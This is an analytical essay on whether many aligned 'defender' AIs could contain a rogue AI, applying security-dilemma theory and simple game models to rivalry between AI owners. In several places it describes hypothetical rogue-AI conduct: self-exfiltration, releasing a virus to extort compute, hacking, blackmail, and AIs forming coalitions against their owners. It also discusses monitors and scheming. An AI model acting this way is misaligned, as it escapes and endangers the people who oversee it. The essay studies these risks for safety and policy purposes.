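# Whether the security dilemma undermines the hope that many AI systems will keep one another in check

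## The claim that many AI systems will check a rogue one

Balance-of-power optimism is the view that a world with many capable AI systems will be reasonably safe, because the systems that behave as intended will together be stronger than any rogue one and will contain it. Its supporters tend to prefer several competing developers to one, and some want companies to publish their strongest models for anyone to run. One objection, from the study of international politics, is that the capabilities a defending system needs against a rogue one also threaten its owner's rivals, who may arm themselves in response and so weaken the common defence.

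An *owner* is the state or company that controls an AI system and directs its use. A system is *aligned* when it does what its owner intends, even if that is bad for others. For example, a system that faithfully plans an invasion for the government that owns it is aligned. A *rogue AI* is a capable system that acts against the wishes of every legitimate owner. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one named Sable, which gets copies of itself out of its developer's control and then creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power. An *attacker* is a person who uses an aligned system to do harm. A *defender AI* is an aligned system whose owner has given it the task and the means to stop rogue AIs or attackers. Optimists usually propose defender AIs as the remedy for both.

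### From OpenAI's founding to Yann LeCun

OpenAI's founders publicized the claim in December 2015, when they announced a non-profit laboratory that would give its work away. Its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, explained the plan to the journalist Steven Levy in an interview that Scott Alexander's blog post *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) quoted at length that month. Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering Dr. Evil along with everyone else. Altman answered that most humans are good and their collective force contains the bad ones, and he expected that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors" in the same way. He was worried about a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

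Musk gave a reason to expect good people to have good AI systems. In a passage quoted in Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread*, he described AI as an extension of each person's will, much as email and phone apps already are, and contrasted this with a large central intelligence that would be "kind of an other". A writer at Elektor Magazine concluded that AI that develops as part of people will be as good and as bad for humanity as people now are for each other. This is a more sober promise than Altman's, because people have at times been very bad for each other, above all when organised into states.

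Alexander thought the plan suited only a future in which AI rose slowly from below human ability to above it. The world would then probably end up with many roughly equal systems that people could adjust until they cooperated, and it would matter a good deal who controlled them. But he feared a "hard takeoff", a leap from animal-level to superhuman ability within weeks. Giving everyone an AI would then achieve little, because people would lose control of all the systems too soon after the first useful one appeared. He also thought that discussing who would "use" a superintelligence assumed that somebody could. And he worried that publishing the designs would let the least careful developer switch one on first, while careful ones were still testing. On the pace of progress, the evidence so far favors Altman's view, since several companies sell systems of comparable ability in 2026. It is still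 unclear whether anyone can control much stronger systems.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the claim its best-known wording in an interview that TIME published in February 2024. He was defending Meta's practice of releasing its models openly. He argued that openness speeds progress for society, so that the "bad guys" always trail behind, and then "it's my good AI against your bad AI". He did not expect AI systems to seek power on their own, since their makers would set their goals. When the interviewer asked about a human building the urge to dominate into a system, LeCun replied that smarter, good AIs would take down ones that behaved badly, whether by poor design or by someone's intent, "the same way we have police or armies."

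The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun pointed to the United States, where the police hold the legal monopoly although many private people own powerful weapons. This answers the objection fairly well for police but not for armies. A police force works under a state that has authority over the people it polices, whereas an army exists because other armies do, and no authority governs them all. LeCun's comparison treats police and armies as alike, and the difference between them is much of the problem with the optimistic claim.

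In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has often debated LeCun, responded to the argument that good AIs would win because good people outnumber bad ones. He argued that an owner's good intentions do not guarantee a well-behaved system, since nobody yet knows how to build one that reliably behaves well. He also objected that the argument considers how many systems are on each side but not what each side can do to the other. A majority of good systems would not necessarily defeat a minority of rogue ones, because a rogue system could choose a form of attack that favours the attacker, such as a pathogen developed in secret and released everywhere at once. Human armies have mostly avoided such weapons because they might infect their own side, a risk that a machine does not face. Bengio added that people should still look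 for countermeasures.

### Barak's ratio argument

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, argued in January 2025 that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. This is the last of six theses in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a post on his blog, Windows on Theory. His opening example is North Korea, whose leader must rank among the most "misaligned" individuals who ever lived. The country has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and probably biological and chemical weapons too. A state with that arsenal might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but North Korea is now a pariah that ranks 178th in income per head. Barak concludes that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. He grants that a lone superintelligence bent on destroying humanity would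 succeed, but argues that one among many would have to contend with the others.

He measures intelligence roughly, in units of compute, the processing power that runs AI systems. Compute can go to attackers, to defenders, or to neutral, profit-driven work. He argues that the present order holds because the world spends more on policing, defence and safety than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on harm. AI will let both sides do more with the same resources. The present order should survive as long as defender intelligence dominates attacker intelligence.

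Barak writes no formula, though his prose translates into one easily. Let D be the defenders' compute and A the attackers', and suppose that peace today requires D/A to exceed some safe ratio r. Now let AI multiply what each unit achieves, by a factor d for defenders and a for attackers. The condition becomes

D/A > r × (a/d).

If AI helps attackers and defenders equally, the old ratio of defenders to attackers still suffices. If it helps attackers three times as much as defenders, a society that was safe at ten to one needs thirty to one. Barak concedes that the safe ratio could change in this way but replies that the amplification is not infinite. That must be right, but defenders may still be unable or unwilling to maintain the ratio they need, and he does not estimate it.

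Barak does give reasons to expect a tolerable number, though he does not claim that they guarantee safety. The attacker's costs may rise faster than the damage, so that killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing them in many small ones. Attackers may also not be limited by intelligence. At Pearl Harbor, on September 11 and on October 7, the defenders would have benefited most from more of it, and attackers who had predicted the outcome better might well not have attacked. Barak also rejects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", on which some level of technology devastates civilisation by default. He thinks that if aligned superintelligences dominate, they will discover each dangerous technology first and leave time to prepare, and that the COVID-19 pandemic showed governments can act fast and harshly when they must.

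The neutral category deserves more attention than Barak gives it. An aligned system that spends its time writing advertising copy does not add to the defence. Suppose 95 per cent of the world's compute runs aligned systems and 5 per cent belongs to attackers. If only a tenth of the aligned compute does defensive work, the defenders' lead is less than two to one. Elsewhere in the essay, Barak asks for a fixed and sufficiently high share of compute to go to safety research, monitoring and mitigation at all times. That would help, but each owner would have to pay for that share and would want to know that the others were paying too.

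North Korea is also a less comforting example than it looks. Its rulers hold back at least partly because they have a country to lose, whereas a rogue system copied across data centres on several continents would have no capital city that others could threaten. The stronger powers have not disarmed North Korea or worked together to contain it, and China is its treaty ally. The case supports Barak's point that relative power matters, but it also shows a dangerous state surviving among much stronger ones that could not agree on what to do about it.

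### Statements from 2026

Barak returned to the subject in July 2026 in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a Windows on Theory essay on how the arrival of very capable AI might go badly. The essay restates the ratio argument in terms of games. Standard game theory assumes that each player has a fixed set of moves, known to both, and unlimited power to calculate. In real contests, a much more intelligent player can predict the opponent's strategy and find moves the opponent has never thought of. If intelligence scales with compute, and good actors have far more compute than bad ones and use it wisely, many contests should therefore come to favour defence. This version has more conditions than the 2025 one, and it doesn't cover every contest. Barak is fairly confident about cybersecurity and much less so about biological weapons.

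The 2026 essay adds a reason to think that AI systems can monitor each other. Barak's impression is that current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that when a model fails at a task, the failure is related to the task. The model might satisfy the letter of an instruction, or violate a constraint that any sensible person would have respected, but it does not pretend to work on the task while covertly pursuing a long-term goal of its own. If so, a model doing a job and a model monitoring it will not conspire, and adding monitors raises the chance of catching a failure. The monitor does not have to be the weaker model. If the systems did share a hidden purpose, extra monitors would be useless, and Barak says he cannot rule out such scheming in more capable models.

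David Dalrymple, known as davidad, made a bolder version of the claim the same month. Until recently he directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million research programme at ARIA, a British public research agency. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he explains that his earlier plans assumed the world would coordinate to make everyone use AI safely. He has now given up that hope because of China's crash programme to end its dependence on foreign chip-making technology. He thinks rogue AI is coming, but so are large numbers of aligned systems. He expects the good systems to combine more easily because they resemble one another, while each rogue system goes wrong in its own way. They could use mathematical proof to verify one another's claims and build a defensive coalition on that basis. He would like a council of between five and thirty-one centres of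 power, with diverse instructions, cultures and underlying models, so that no single defector could do much damage.

Davidad puts the chance of catastrophe below 5 per cent. Much of his confidence rests on years of questioning successive models to see whether they were becoming wise, and he admits that he cannot pass this evidence on to others. His list of remaining dangers includes a military first strike with an unproven weapon and a clash of "warring gods", two strong and violent coalitions. So he allows that the systems that were supposed to restrain each other could form two camps.

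### Four premises

With the differences of wording removed, balance-of-power optimism comes to an argument with four premises:

1. Most capable AI systems are aligned with their owners.
2. Relative power decides the outcome. A system that its opponents sufficiently outweigh will lose, however capable it is in absolute terms.
3. The defenders' combined resources exceed the rogue system's by the needed margin.
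4. The owners will direct their systems against the rogue system together.

If all four premises hold, the rogue system fails. Most of the published disagreement concerns the first two. Alexander and Bengio doubt that developers can align very capable systems at all, while Barak's idea of bounded misalignment and davidad's reports of growing wisdom are reasons to think they can, or nearly can. Bengio's pathogen example challenges premise 2, because the size of the defending majority does not matter if nobody can stop a first strike.

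Premises 3 and 4 have drawn less criticism. Altman, LeCun and Barak mostly assume that the good side will act together. Yet premise 1 does not support premise 4, and in one respect it makes premise 4 harder to defend, because the more faithfully a system does what its owner intends, the more its conduct depends on the owner's quarrels, fears and alliances. A perfectly aligned American system and a perfectly aligned Chinese one will cooperate against a rogue system exactly as far as their governments want them to.

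Davidad's coalition avoids this difficulty by having the AI systems themselves cooperate. They would recognise one another as good and act on that recognition, and he objects to training that teaches models they have no say in what happens to them. Such a system is not aligned in the strict sense, because it might join a coalition against its owner's wishes. The owners' rivalry would matter less, but they would give up final control over the use of force, and a coalition strong enough to subdue any rogue system could also subdue any owner.

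On Windows on Theory, Barak opposes arrangements that cede more control to a "good" AI. He would not want an "AI Snowden" that leaked classified documents on its own judgement, even though he thinks Edward Snowden's revelations did some good for American civil liberties. He wants AI monitors that follow predictable rules and report to human bodies with the authority to act. LeCun's police and armies would also be under human control, since police and armies take orders, and so would Musk's extensions of individual will. In all these versions, the owners use AI to do the policing, which makes premise 4 a claim about human politics. Barak's kind of monitoring can keep one company's or one government's systems in order, but it gives nobody the right to inspect a rival's.

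### What the law allows a defender

Even if the owners are willing, their defender systems start with a handicap, because the people and organisations behind an aligned system are bound by the law and a rogue system can ignore it. The rogue can spread to any server it can break into, pay human helpers from hacked bank accounts, and deceive or blackmail anyone who stands in its way. A defender that did the same would expose its owner to prosecution and to a public backlash that would probably grow with the system's power. A defender that stays within the law can draw on legitimate funding, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Whether these advantages make up for the handicap depends on how fast the rogue moves and how much it can achieve by illegal means alone.

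How much latitude a defender has depends on the kind of body that operates it. Existing institutions suggest five legal forms.

| Legal form | What it may do | Where its authority runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its clients' own systems from clear attacks | It has few lawful options beyond those clients' servers |
| Police | Use wider powers against a lawbreaker | It must wait for a crime, and its powers stop at the border |
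| Army | Act abroad, whatever the other country's law says | The law of war binds it, it may not normally act against its own citizens, and the other side may treat its operations as acts of war |
| Security service | Operate in secret at home or abroad, perhaps outside local law | Discovery can lead to escalation |
| Sovereign | Take any action that the constitution permits, as the head of government's close adviser or in the government's place | It may need a democratic mandate of its own, which voters may refuse |

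A police system could leave large gaps. It would have no grounds to act against a rogue that gained power by persuasion alone, without committing a crime, or one that stayed on foreign servers. Consent can close part of the gap, since a company that has lost control of its system will probably welcome help in stopping it. But an owner may refuse, either because it does not regard its system as a threat or because it wants the system to take over, believing that the machine would run things better. In the second case the system is not rogue, because it is doing what its owner intends, but that distinction matters little to the owner's neighbours.

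Legislators could loosen the rules for defenders, or a company could hand its best system to its government, which has more freedom to act than any firm. Either step would make the defence more effective, but it would also give one state control of a system with the power and permission to break into other people's computers. Armies and security services can most readily pursue a rogue system across a border. They are also the institutions that other states watch most nervously, and the security dilemma begins with that fear.

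Premises 3 and 4 therefore assume that the owners do not fear one another. Premise 3 adds up their resources as though each owner would commit its whole share against the rogue and keep none to guard against the others. Premise 4 assumes that they direct those resources jointly, which means tolerating each other's defender systems close to their own networks. Barak's July 2026 essay on Windows on Theory shows how strong these assumptions are. He wants the good actors' compute to dominate, but he also lists a shift of power towards authoritarian countries among the ways the future could go wrong, and he wants the United States and its democratic allies to keep their edge over China. The Chinese government would have to contribute a large part of any worldwide majority of aligned compute, yet it has good reason to doubt that it counts among the good actors.

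## The security dilemma and the objection built on it

In political science, a security dilemma arises when one party's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. John Herz, who named the dilemma, argued in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) that it occurs wherever groups live side by side with no authority above them. Each group has to worry that another will attack or subdue it, so it gathers power. Its neighbours then feel less safe and prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely secure, the competition has no natural end, even if every group wants only safety.

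Robert Jervis turned this observation into a theory in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which argues that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. A householder can bar the windows and avoid dark streets without threatening the neighbors, but states rarely have such harmless options. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. The Germans knew that in any quarrel their own colonies and merchant ships would be vulnerable to it, whatever the British intended.

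A defender AI resembles the British navy more than LeCun's police force. The navy patrolled a space that everyone used, and its reach made it both useful and frightening. A defender AI that can chase a rogue system through servers in any country has the same kind of reach. But the security dilemma fits some owners better than others. No authority can protect the Chinese government from the American one, whereas courts and police protect two American companies from each other, so neither needs the ability to cripple the other to feel safe.

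### Jervis's two variables

The security dilemma is plainly worse at some times than at others, so anarchy alone cannot explain it. Jervis therefore looked for what makes it milder or more severe, and settled on the offence-defence balance and what he called differentiation, or distinguishability.

In the long run, the balance between attack and defence depends on how much an owner must spend on defence to offset a given amount of spending on attack. Suppose one owner adds 10 units of capability. If its rival needs only half as much to feel as safe as before, the rival adds 5, the first owner responds with 2.5, and the additions keep shrinking until the total levels off at about 20 units. If each addition has to be a fifth larger than the one before, the total grows without limit. In the short run, the balance depends on whether an owner does better to strike first with what it already has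 or to wait. If striking first is better, a crisis can start a war that neither side wanted.

Distinguishability is how well a rival can tell a defensive system or posture from an offensive one. When the two look different, peaceful states can recognise each other, they get warning before an attack, and they can agree to ban the offensive kind. Jervis thought that a clear difference comes close to abolishing the dilemma, whereas a defensive advantage only eases it. He knew that the line is hard to draw. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis's own test was whether a weapon can keep an enemy out without being able to enter the enemy's land. A fortress passes this test, and so does Russia's broad railway gauge, which made it harder for any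 army to cross the border in either direction.

Together the two variables give four possible worlds.

| Balance and distinguishability | Rating | Historical example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence has the advantage and postures look alike | Doubly dangerous | Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it | One system finds software flaws for repair or for attack, and attackers use them before owners can patch them |
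| Defence has the advantage and postures look alike | A dilemma, but the parties' needs may be compatible | Most periods of history | The same system serves both purposes, but owners patch most flaws in time |
| Offence has the advantage and postures differ | No dilemma, but aggression is possible | A hypothetical nuclear standoff in which each side can hunt down the other's missile submarines | Rivals can see that a defender AI cannot leave its owner's network, but attacking systems often beat it |
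| Defence has the advantage and postures differ | Doubly stable | Europe before 1914, had its leaders understood trenches and machine guns | Defender AIs that visibly cannot leave home stop most attacks |

Europe before the First World War appears twice because its leaders were wrong about their own weapons. The defence was overwhelmingly strong, but they remembered Bismarck's quick victories and expected another short war, so they planned to attack and rushed to mobilise. Jervis argued that if they had known how strong the defence was, each side would have run for its own trenches, which would have threatened nobody. AI owners could make the same mistake, or the opposite one, and they have much less experience to go on than the generals of 1914.

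### A game between two owners

A simple game shows why two owners who would both prefer restraint may arm anyway. They choose at the same time between restraint and arming, which means building or deploying AI capabilities that each could use against the other. The table gives one owner's payoffs, and the other's are the mirror image.

| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner restrains** | 4 | 0 |
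| **Owner arms** | 3 | 2 |

If both owners show restraint, each gets 4, the best outcome for both. An owner that arms alone gets 3. It is safe, but it has paid for weapons it did not need and has lost a partner. If both arm, each gets 2. An owner that shows restraint while its rival arms gets 0 and is at the rival's mercy.

Let p be the probability that the rival will restrain. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, since it yields 4 if the rival restrains and 0 if not. Arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice only if

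4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3.

So an owner that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to restrain should arm, even though mutual restraint is both owners' first choice. Restraining when the rival arms loses 2 (the gap between 2 and 0), while arming when the rival restrains loses 1. The threshold is the first loss divided by the sum of both, so an owner should restrain only if it thinks the rival is more than 2/3 likely to do so.

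Backups and spare systems would help if they let a restrained owner survive an attack. If that raised the owner's payoff from 0 to 1, the threshold under the same rule would fall to one half. If instead arming alone brings a commanding lead and is worth 3.8 rather than 3, the threshold rises to about 91 per cent. Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. States that can survive being exploited have time to see what the other side does before they respond, and their relaxed posture makes their neighbours less nervous.

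Game theorists call this structure a stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's. Hunters who cooperate will trap a stag and all eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, which he likes less than venison, the others go hungry. He might do so because he doubts that the others will stay. The security dilemma adds a reason for such doubts, since the arms a rival buys purely for protection are still threatening. Unlike the hunters, states also have to worry that a government that is content today may have a different leader tomorrow, and no leader can bind a successor.

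Officials can make matters worse by overlooking the best outcome. Jervis found a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, compared what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did. He concluded that Britain should build, but he never considered that neither country might.

### Rivalries that look similar

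A commercial race differs from a security dilemma because fear is not its main cause. A company that releases a better coding assistant takes customers from its competitors and may even bankrupt them, but it does not threaten their safety. It would want to win just as much if it knew that every competitor was harmless, so reassurance would not slow the race. The two can overlap, however, because a race for customers may produce a system that is very good at breaking into computers. A foreign government will care about that ability whatever the company's reason for building the system.

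A prisoner's dilemma differs from the game above only in that an owner's best outcome is to arm alone. If arming alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each owner would do better by arming whatever the rival did, and no amount of trust would change that. Each would be tempted to exploit the other as well as afraid of being exploited. Jervis noted that owners who meet repeatedly can still come to cooperate, because each may give up the chance to cheat if the other does too. But they would need some penalty for cheating, whereas in the stag hunt they need only be confident enough in each other.

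A government that wants to dominate its neighbours will arm however safe it feels, and concessions may help it. People who know about the security dilemma may mistake such aggression for fear. In the 1930s, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War, British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom a fair settlement would satisfy. Jervis, who did much to establish the concept of the security dilemma, judged that this policy helped to destroy Europe.

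From outside, all these rivalries may look alike, with rivals stockpiling chips and doing research in secret. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, observed that behaviour alone rarely reveals which kind of rivalry is at work, because hope of gain and fear of loss can lead to the same hostile act. If it did, governments would notice they were in a security dilemma and try to get out of it.

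### How much trust is enough

In the two-owner game, mutual restraint and mutual arming are both stable, because each owner does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Which one results depends on those expectations, which depend partly on motives.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, analyse a family of games that includes this one. Each player is either normal, with the preferences in the table, or "bad", which means it always arms. If a normal rival would certainly restrain, an owner should arm when it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival is bad. The rival can work this out and will arm too, even if it fully trusts the owner's motives. Serious mistrust on one side is therefore enough to make both arm, whether or not the suspicion is correct.

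Milder suspicion can have the same effect when each side also doubts that the other trusts it. Suppose an owner is 90 per cent sure that its rival means well, but thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a well-meaning rival would arm out of nervousness. It then puts the chance of restraint at 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent. That is just below the two-thirds threshold, so it arms. If the rival reasons the same way, it arms too, and each side's fear that the other would arm proves correct.

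Andrew Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side is benign, meaning that it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) showed that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes a two-round version of Kydd's model. The players first interact with fairly small stakes, see what the other does, and then interact again with larger stakes. The opening stakes have to be low enough for a benign player to risk cooperating, and high enough that a hostile one would rather take the immediate gain than pretend to be benign.

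Using the payoffs above, suppose a hostile owner values arming alone at 4 and mutual restraint at 3, with its other payoffs unchanged, and each side thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the other is benign. A benign owner will risk restraint in the first round if the stakes are at most 40 per cent of those in the second. A hostile owner will fake restraint if they are below about 29 per cent, because it gives up little now for the chance to gain more by betraying the other side later. Between those figures only benign owners show restraint, so restraint proves good faith. Lower trust narrows this range and moves it down, but never eliminates it.

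This is good news for AI owners in principle. It also explains why a public promise to use AI responsibly reassures nobody, since a hostile owner could make the same promise just as easily. A more useful first step would be to give up something a hostile owner would want to keep. But the model works only if that first step is small, and owners may not see any step as small if they believe that the first to build a much stronger system could dominate the rest permanently.

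People are also less trusting than the model predicts. Yoder and Haynes had volunteers play the game in a laboratory and found that intermediate stakes worked best, as Kydd's theory predicts. But failures to cooperate were much more common among benign players than they should have been in theory. Low initial trust was also a serious obstacle, whereas in the theory it only calls for a smaller first step. Unlike the volunteers, heads of government have advisers and more time to think. They also have more to lose, which could make them either more careful or more suspicious.

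Scholars disagree about how often well-meaning rivals end up in conflict. Kydd concluded in a 2005 book that such tragic cases probably make up a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. The two-owner game, in which players know nothing about each other beyond their initial beliefs, gives a gloomier result. If slightly more than a third of owners are bad and everyone knows the proportion, everyone arms. In about 44 per cent of pairs (two thirds squared), both owners would have preferred mutual restraint.

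Acemoglu and Wolitzky challenge Kydd's conclusion on other grounds. In their repeated version of the game, tragic conflict can remain likely even when mistakes about the other side's actions become extremely rare, because a mistake may be private. For example, a Chinese agency might mistake a routine American scan of the internet for an attack and retaliate. Unaware of the mistake, the Americans see an unprovoked attack and respond. Neither government has lied or wanted a fight, but each now has what looks like good evidence against the other. The result may be permanent conflict or long spells of conflict between periods of peace, depending on what the players can observe and remember.

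### The objection in five premises

The objection to balance-of-power optimism applies this theory to defender AIs. It has five premises:

- **A.** Stopping a capable rogue AI takes strong defender AIs that work under loose constraints.
- **B.** The powers that make them effective against a rogue also work against rival owners.
- **C.** Rivals cannot tell which use an owner intends.
- **D.** Rivals therefore arm.
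- **E.** Their arming weakens the joint defence against the rogue.

If all five are true, the optimist's remedy undermines itself, because building defender AIs drives apart the owners who were supposed to use them together.

Premise A rules out the solution in which each owner stays safe by guarding only its own network. A defender AI limited to that job would be like a fortress, which by Jervis's test threatens nobody. But a rogue system that has spread to other countries can attack from there, so somebody has to go after it. France was in a similar position after the First World War. It had promised to protect its allies in Eastern Europe, and it could keep that promise only by being ready to attack Germany from the west. Jervis pointed out that a France able to do this would have been a danger to Germany even if it never meant to expand. A promise to stop rogue AI wherever it appears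 is a much wider commitment, and keeping it requires the ability to attack much farther from home.

Premises B and C are mainly claims about technology, but C has a political side that engineering cannot remove. Even if Chinese inspectors could read every line of an American defender's code and confirm that it was hunting only rogue systems, they would not know what the next president would order it to do. An owner can probably redirect an AI system faster than a navy can rebuild its fleet, so a correct judgement about the system's current purpose may soon be out of date.

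The game above gives the basic mechanism for D, and China's response in 2026 to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, tests it. The mechanism works faster when the first owner assumes that its good intentions are obvious. In 1949, when the US Senate was considering the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson testified that only an aggressor had reason to fear it. Senator Tom Connally agreed and compared the treaty to a law against burglary. Jervis used the exchange to show how this error reinforces itself, because if only the guilty could object, any objection is proof of guilt. An American official could easily say the same of a defender AI and treat China's complaints as an admission of guilt.

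A rival can also conclude through sound reasoning that a state is hostile. Glaser (1997) noted in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that a spiral requires only some suspicion that the state building up its forces already feels safe. A state that feels safe doesn't need more arms for protection, so ambition becomes the more likely explanation. Rivals are especially likely to draw this inference about the United States, the strongest AI power. Its officials may feel vulnerable to rogue systems, but Chinese planners will see a country that is already ahead and still building.

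E is the premise that most needs its own argument, because it does not follow from the other four and B counts against it. If the powers that stop a rogue AI also work against rivals, then what owners build against their rivals may also work against a rogue. Two heavily armed owners might have more means of stopping a rogue AI than two restrained owners would. Arming weakens the joint defence only if the owners also keep their best systems back to guard against each other, stop sharing warnings, or rush to deploy systems that are more likely to go rogue themselves.

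A and B also change the payoffs in the two-owner game. If strong defenders are necessary, and any strong defender counts as arming, then two owners that both show restraint are exposed to the rogue, and mutual restraint is worth less than 4. If its value falls to 2.5, arming alone, at 3, becomes the best outcome, and the stag hunt turns into a prisoner's dilemma. Trust will not solve that. The owners would need an arrangement, such as a jointly run defender, that keeps the rogue in check without giving either owner a weapon against the other. Davidad's coalition of AI systems is one proposal of this kind.

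### Doubts about the concept

Critics of the security dilemma have mostly argued that it understates the role of aggressive aims in international conflict. The political scientist Randall Schweller argued in 1996 that conflict needs a greedy party, one that wants more than security. If every state wanted only to be safe, and knew that the others did too, they would have nothing to fight about. If one of them is greedy, its neighbours are right to arm, and the situation is not a security dilemma.

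The usual reply is that the mere possibility of a greedy party is enough to cause competition. Glaser holds that states content with what they have can still compete, because they are uncertain about one another's motives and their defensive measures threaten others. The game supports this, since a one-in-three suspicion of greed has the same effect whether or not it is true. Schweller still has a point, because such a suspicion would be hard to sustain in a world where nobody had ever been greedy. But recorded history gives AI owners reason to be suspicious.

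If Schweller is right and some AI owners do seek dominance, the joint defence would be in at least as much trouble, because one of its members would be waiting for a chance to turn on the others. An owner seeking dominance would arm even if every defender were plainly harmless, and its rivals would have to arm against it. Premises B and C would matter less, while D would hold for a simpler reason. The remedy would also change, because reassurance would be useless or worse, and the other owners would have to defend themselves against the one seeking dominance as well as any rogue.

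Jervis came to doubt that the security dilemma explained the Cold War, its most famous application. After going through the newly opened archives, he concluded that the conflict's root was a clash of social systems, with only elements of a security dilemma. Soviet leaders were not planning to conquer Western Europe, but they thought history was moving towards communism and that they had a duty to help it along, so a guarantee of the existing order would not have satisfied them. Stalin in particular was almost impossible to reassure, and needed foreign enemies to justify his rule at home. American leaders would gladly have kept things as they were, but they thought this impossible, so they tried to reduce Soviet power wherever they could, and the effects were hard to distinguish from those of expansion.

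He called this a "deep" security dilemma. Both sides may be willing to give up expansion in exchange for safety, but no arrangement would make both feel safe. For instance, if each side needs the larger army to feel safe, no treaty can satisfy both. Barak's wish that the United States and its allies keep their edge over China is of this kind. If owners want dominance because they see no other way to be safe, the distinction between fear and greed largely disappears, and better information about motives will not help much.

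Still, the Cold War offers more hope than this diagnosis suggests. Jervis made a partial exception for the arms competition after the mid-1960s, when leaders on both sides were motivated more by fear of inferiority than by hope of gain, and greater empathy could have brought them closer to a common interest. The fear of nuclear war also made them careful. In the Cuban missile crisis, each side gave up more, or asked for less, than it probably had to, because failure to agree would have been so terrible. An optimist can reasonably hope that fear of a rogue AI would make rival owners careful too. But that fear would have to be as vivid as the fear of nuclear war, and the owners would have to agree that the rogue AI was a danger to all of them, not just to the one that had lost control of it.

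The most useful response to the critics comes from Glaser, who separates whether a state is greedy from whether it is insecure. A state can be both. Restraint towards a greedy state that feels secure is always a mistake, because it gives that state an advantage without reducing any fear. Restraint towards a greedy state that is also afraid may be worthwhile, since fear may be causing much of its arming. Glaser also found that even a state everyone knows to be content may attack if it is frightened enough, so its rivals must know both that it is content and that it is not afraid of them.

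If some AI owners do seek dominance, it matters whether they are also afraid. A Chinese government might want to lead the world in AI and also fear an American attack on its networks. If the Americans could show that their defender AIs posed no such threat, that government might arm less, though it would still want to lead.

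## What rivalry between owners does to defence against a rogue system

Premise E, that arming weakens the joint defence against a rogue AI, is the least secure of the five. The United States and the Soviet Union aimed thousands of nuclear warheads at each other, yet they came to see that both would benefit from keeping nuclear weapons from others. The political scientist James Fearon cites this precedent in his contribution to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), and suggests that the United States and China may find a similar common interest in controlling AI that can design biological weapons. Rival owners could likewise distrust each other, arm heavily and still join forces against a rogue AI. Their success would depend on what they had built and how much of it they were willing to use.

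### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that n owners each devote c units of compute to security of any kind, and that each aims a share s of it at its rivals. When a rogue AI appears, an owner can turn a fraction k of that share against it. Owners also duplicate work and keep things from one another, so only a fraction e of their combined effort counts. Then

effective defence = n × c × e × [(1 − s) + k × s].

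The bracket equals 1 − s(1 − k), so rivalry takes away from the defence only the forces that are aimed at rivals and cannot be redirected.

Suppose the rogue system holds 10 units and containing it takes 40, a safe ratio of four to one in Barak's terms. Five owners hold 20 units each, the sharing efficiency is 0.8, and each owner aims 70 per cent of its effort at the other owners.

| Situation | Effective defence | Needed | Outcome |
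|---|---|---|---|
| Owners can redirect a fifth of their arms (k = 0.2) | 35.2 | 40 | Failure |
| Owners can redirect three fifths (k = 0.6) | 57.6 | 40 | Success |
| k = 0.2, and every owner doubles its compute | 70.4 | 40 | Success |
| The same, but the rogue's resources double too | 70.4 | 80 | Failure |
| k = 0.2 and doubled compute, but sharing efficiency falls to 0.4 | 35.2 | 40 | Failure |

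So premise E can be true of some owners and false of others who are just as hostile. In the example, this depends on whether they can redirect more than about 29 per cent of their arms. An arms race that doubles every owner's compute makes a failing defence succeed, unless it also strengthens the rogue or halves what the owners share.

Rivalry does harm if owners take the compute for arming from work on rogue AI, but much of it may come from commercial work that would never have protected anyone. Suppose that without rivals each owner would put only 6 units into security and the other 14 into selling advertising. The joint defence would then be 24, well below the 35.2 that the heavily armed owners provide.

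### Forces and warnings held back

Some arms are easy to redirect against a rogue system. A system that finds and closes holes in software, or that tracks intruders through a network, does the same job whoever the intruder is. A system trained to locate a rival's submarines would contribute almost nothing. If owners arm mostly with cyber capability, k could be high.

But an owner that uses its best systems against a rogue is exposed to its rivals while those systems are occupied. It will therefore want its rivals to commit their best systems at the same time, even if it is willing to do its share of the work. So k depends partly on trust between owners. That trust would be lowest during a confrontation, such as one over Taiwan, which is also when a rogue AI capable of planning would have the most reason to act.

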